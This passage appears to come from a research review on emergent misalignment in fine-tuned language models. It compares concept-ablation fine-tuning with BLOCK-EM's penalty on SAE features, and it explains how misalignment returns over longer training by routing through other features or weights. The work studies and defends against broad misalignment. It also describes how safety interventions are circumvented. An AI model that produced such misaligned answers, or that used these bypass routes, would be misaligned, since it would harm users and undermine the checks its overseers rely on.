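Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes whatever the residual stream contains along the chosen directions on every pass through the network during training. The finished model runs without the deletion. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method cut the misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in another model.

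They tried a simpler version themselves, deleting only the persona direction from Qwen2.5-32B while training it on insecure code with LoRA. Afterwards, 1.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% when they deleted a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code about as often, so it had learned the task while relying less on the persona. Each condition had only one training run.

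Working against the persona reduced misalignment in one experiment and doubled it in another. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the training data. They think a model that can't use the persona as a shortcut to insecure code will learn to write the code another way. Bad medical advice, in their view, is closer to the persona, so the persona is part of a broader solution, and the model restores it when something suppresses it.

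The type of intervention could explain the difference just as well. If a method subtracts a constant amount of the persona, the model can compensate by supplying more of it, and training reinforces this. Deletion removes everything along the persona direction, whether the weights supply 9 or 50. Supplying more therefore doesn't change the training error, so gradient descent doesn't push the weights to do so, and no hidden excess builds up to appear later.

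The two experiments also differed in model size and training method. Deleting the persona direction while a model trains on bad medical advice would show whether the data or the intervention matters more.

### Blocking features, and how misalignment gets round the block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide some evidence that the type of intervention matters. They also worked against misaligned features during training on openly bad advice, and misalignment fell sharply. Their method penalises changes in 20 SAE features in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The training loss is

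*L* = *L*(training data) + *λ* × [ Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)² + Σ max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)² ]

where *z* is a feature's activity in the model as it trains, *z*₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum covers features that rise in misaligned models, and the second covers features that fall. If a rising feature starts at 2 and training takes it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training takes it to 1, there is no penalty.

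Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the features by comparing the original model with one misaligned by training on bad financial advice. They looked for features that could cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one. A feature whose activation had fallen after the training qualified only if lowering it made the original model misbehave. Lowering many of OpenAI's protective features had only a weak effect of this kind.

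After training on bad financial advice without a penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% and a very strong one to 2.8%, though the strong one also made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising the same features also worked when the training data was bad health, legal, career, education or car advice, or vulnerable code. With a well-chosen penalty, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of data, and the models still learned nearly all of the narrow task. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting each reduced misalignment less for a similar loss in task performance. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

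All these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

The features might have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer applied to what it was meant to target. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the SAE could still reconstruct the model's activations well.

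Later layers might have learned to produce misaligned answers from harmless activity in the blocked layer. To test this, the researchers froze all the later layers, but misalignment still returned.

The remaining possibility is that earlier layers came to act through other features in the same layer. When the researchers repeated their search on the relapsed model, they found new features that could steer it towards or away from misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower over long training. Replacing the blocked layer's activity with the original model's on every answer token also eliminated misaligned answers, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it also gives the later layers the original model's activity.

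In the toy sum, the penalty holds one feature near its original level, but the training data still reward a total of 5. Four other features can supply 1.25 each. Training eventually reaches the total this way, but it takes longer, perhaps because each of these features fits the data less efficiently. Blocking weights seems to have the same weakness as blocking features. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which freezing the parameters most closely linked to safety did not preserve safety during fine-tuning.

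Opposition would also be harder to find in tuned models if they have several interchangeable routes to the same behaviour. Researchers who find one harmful feature inactive may conclude that tuning bypassed the behaviour, when other features are still pushing towards it. Conversely, if a behaviour returns after they weaken a supposed pull, they may conclude that the pull was suppressing it, when the behaviour may have returned through features that the pull never opposed.
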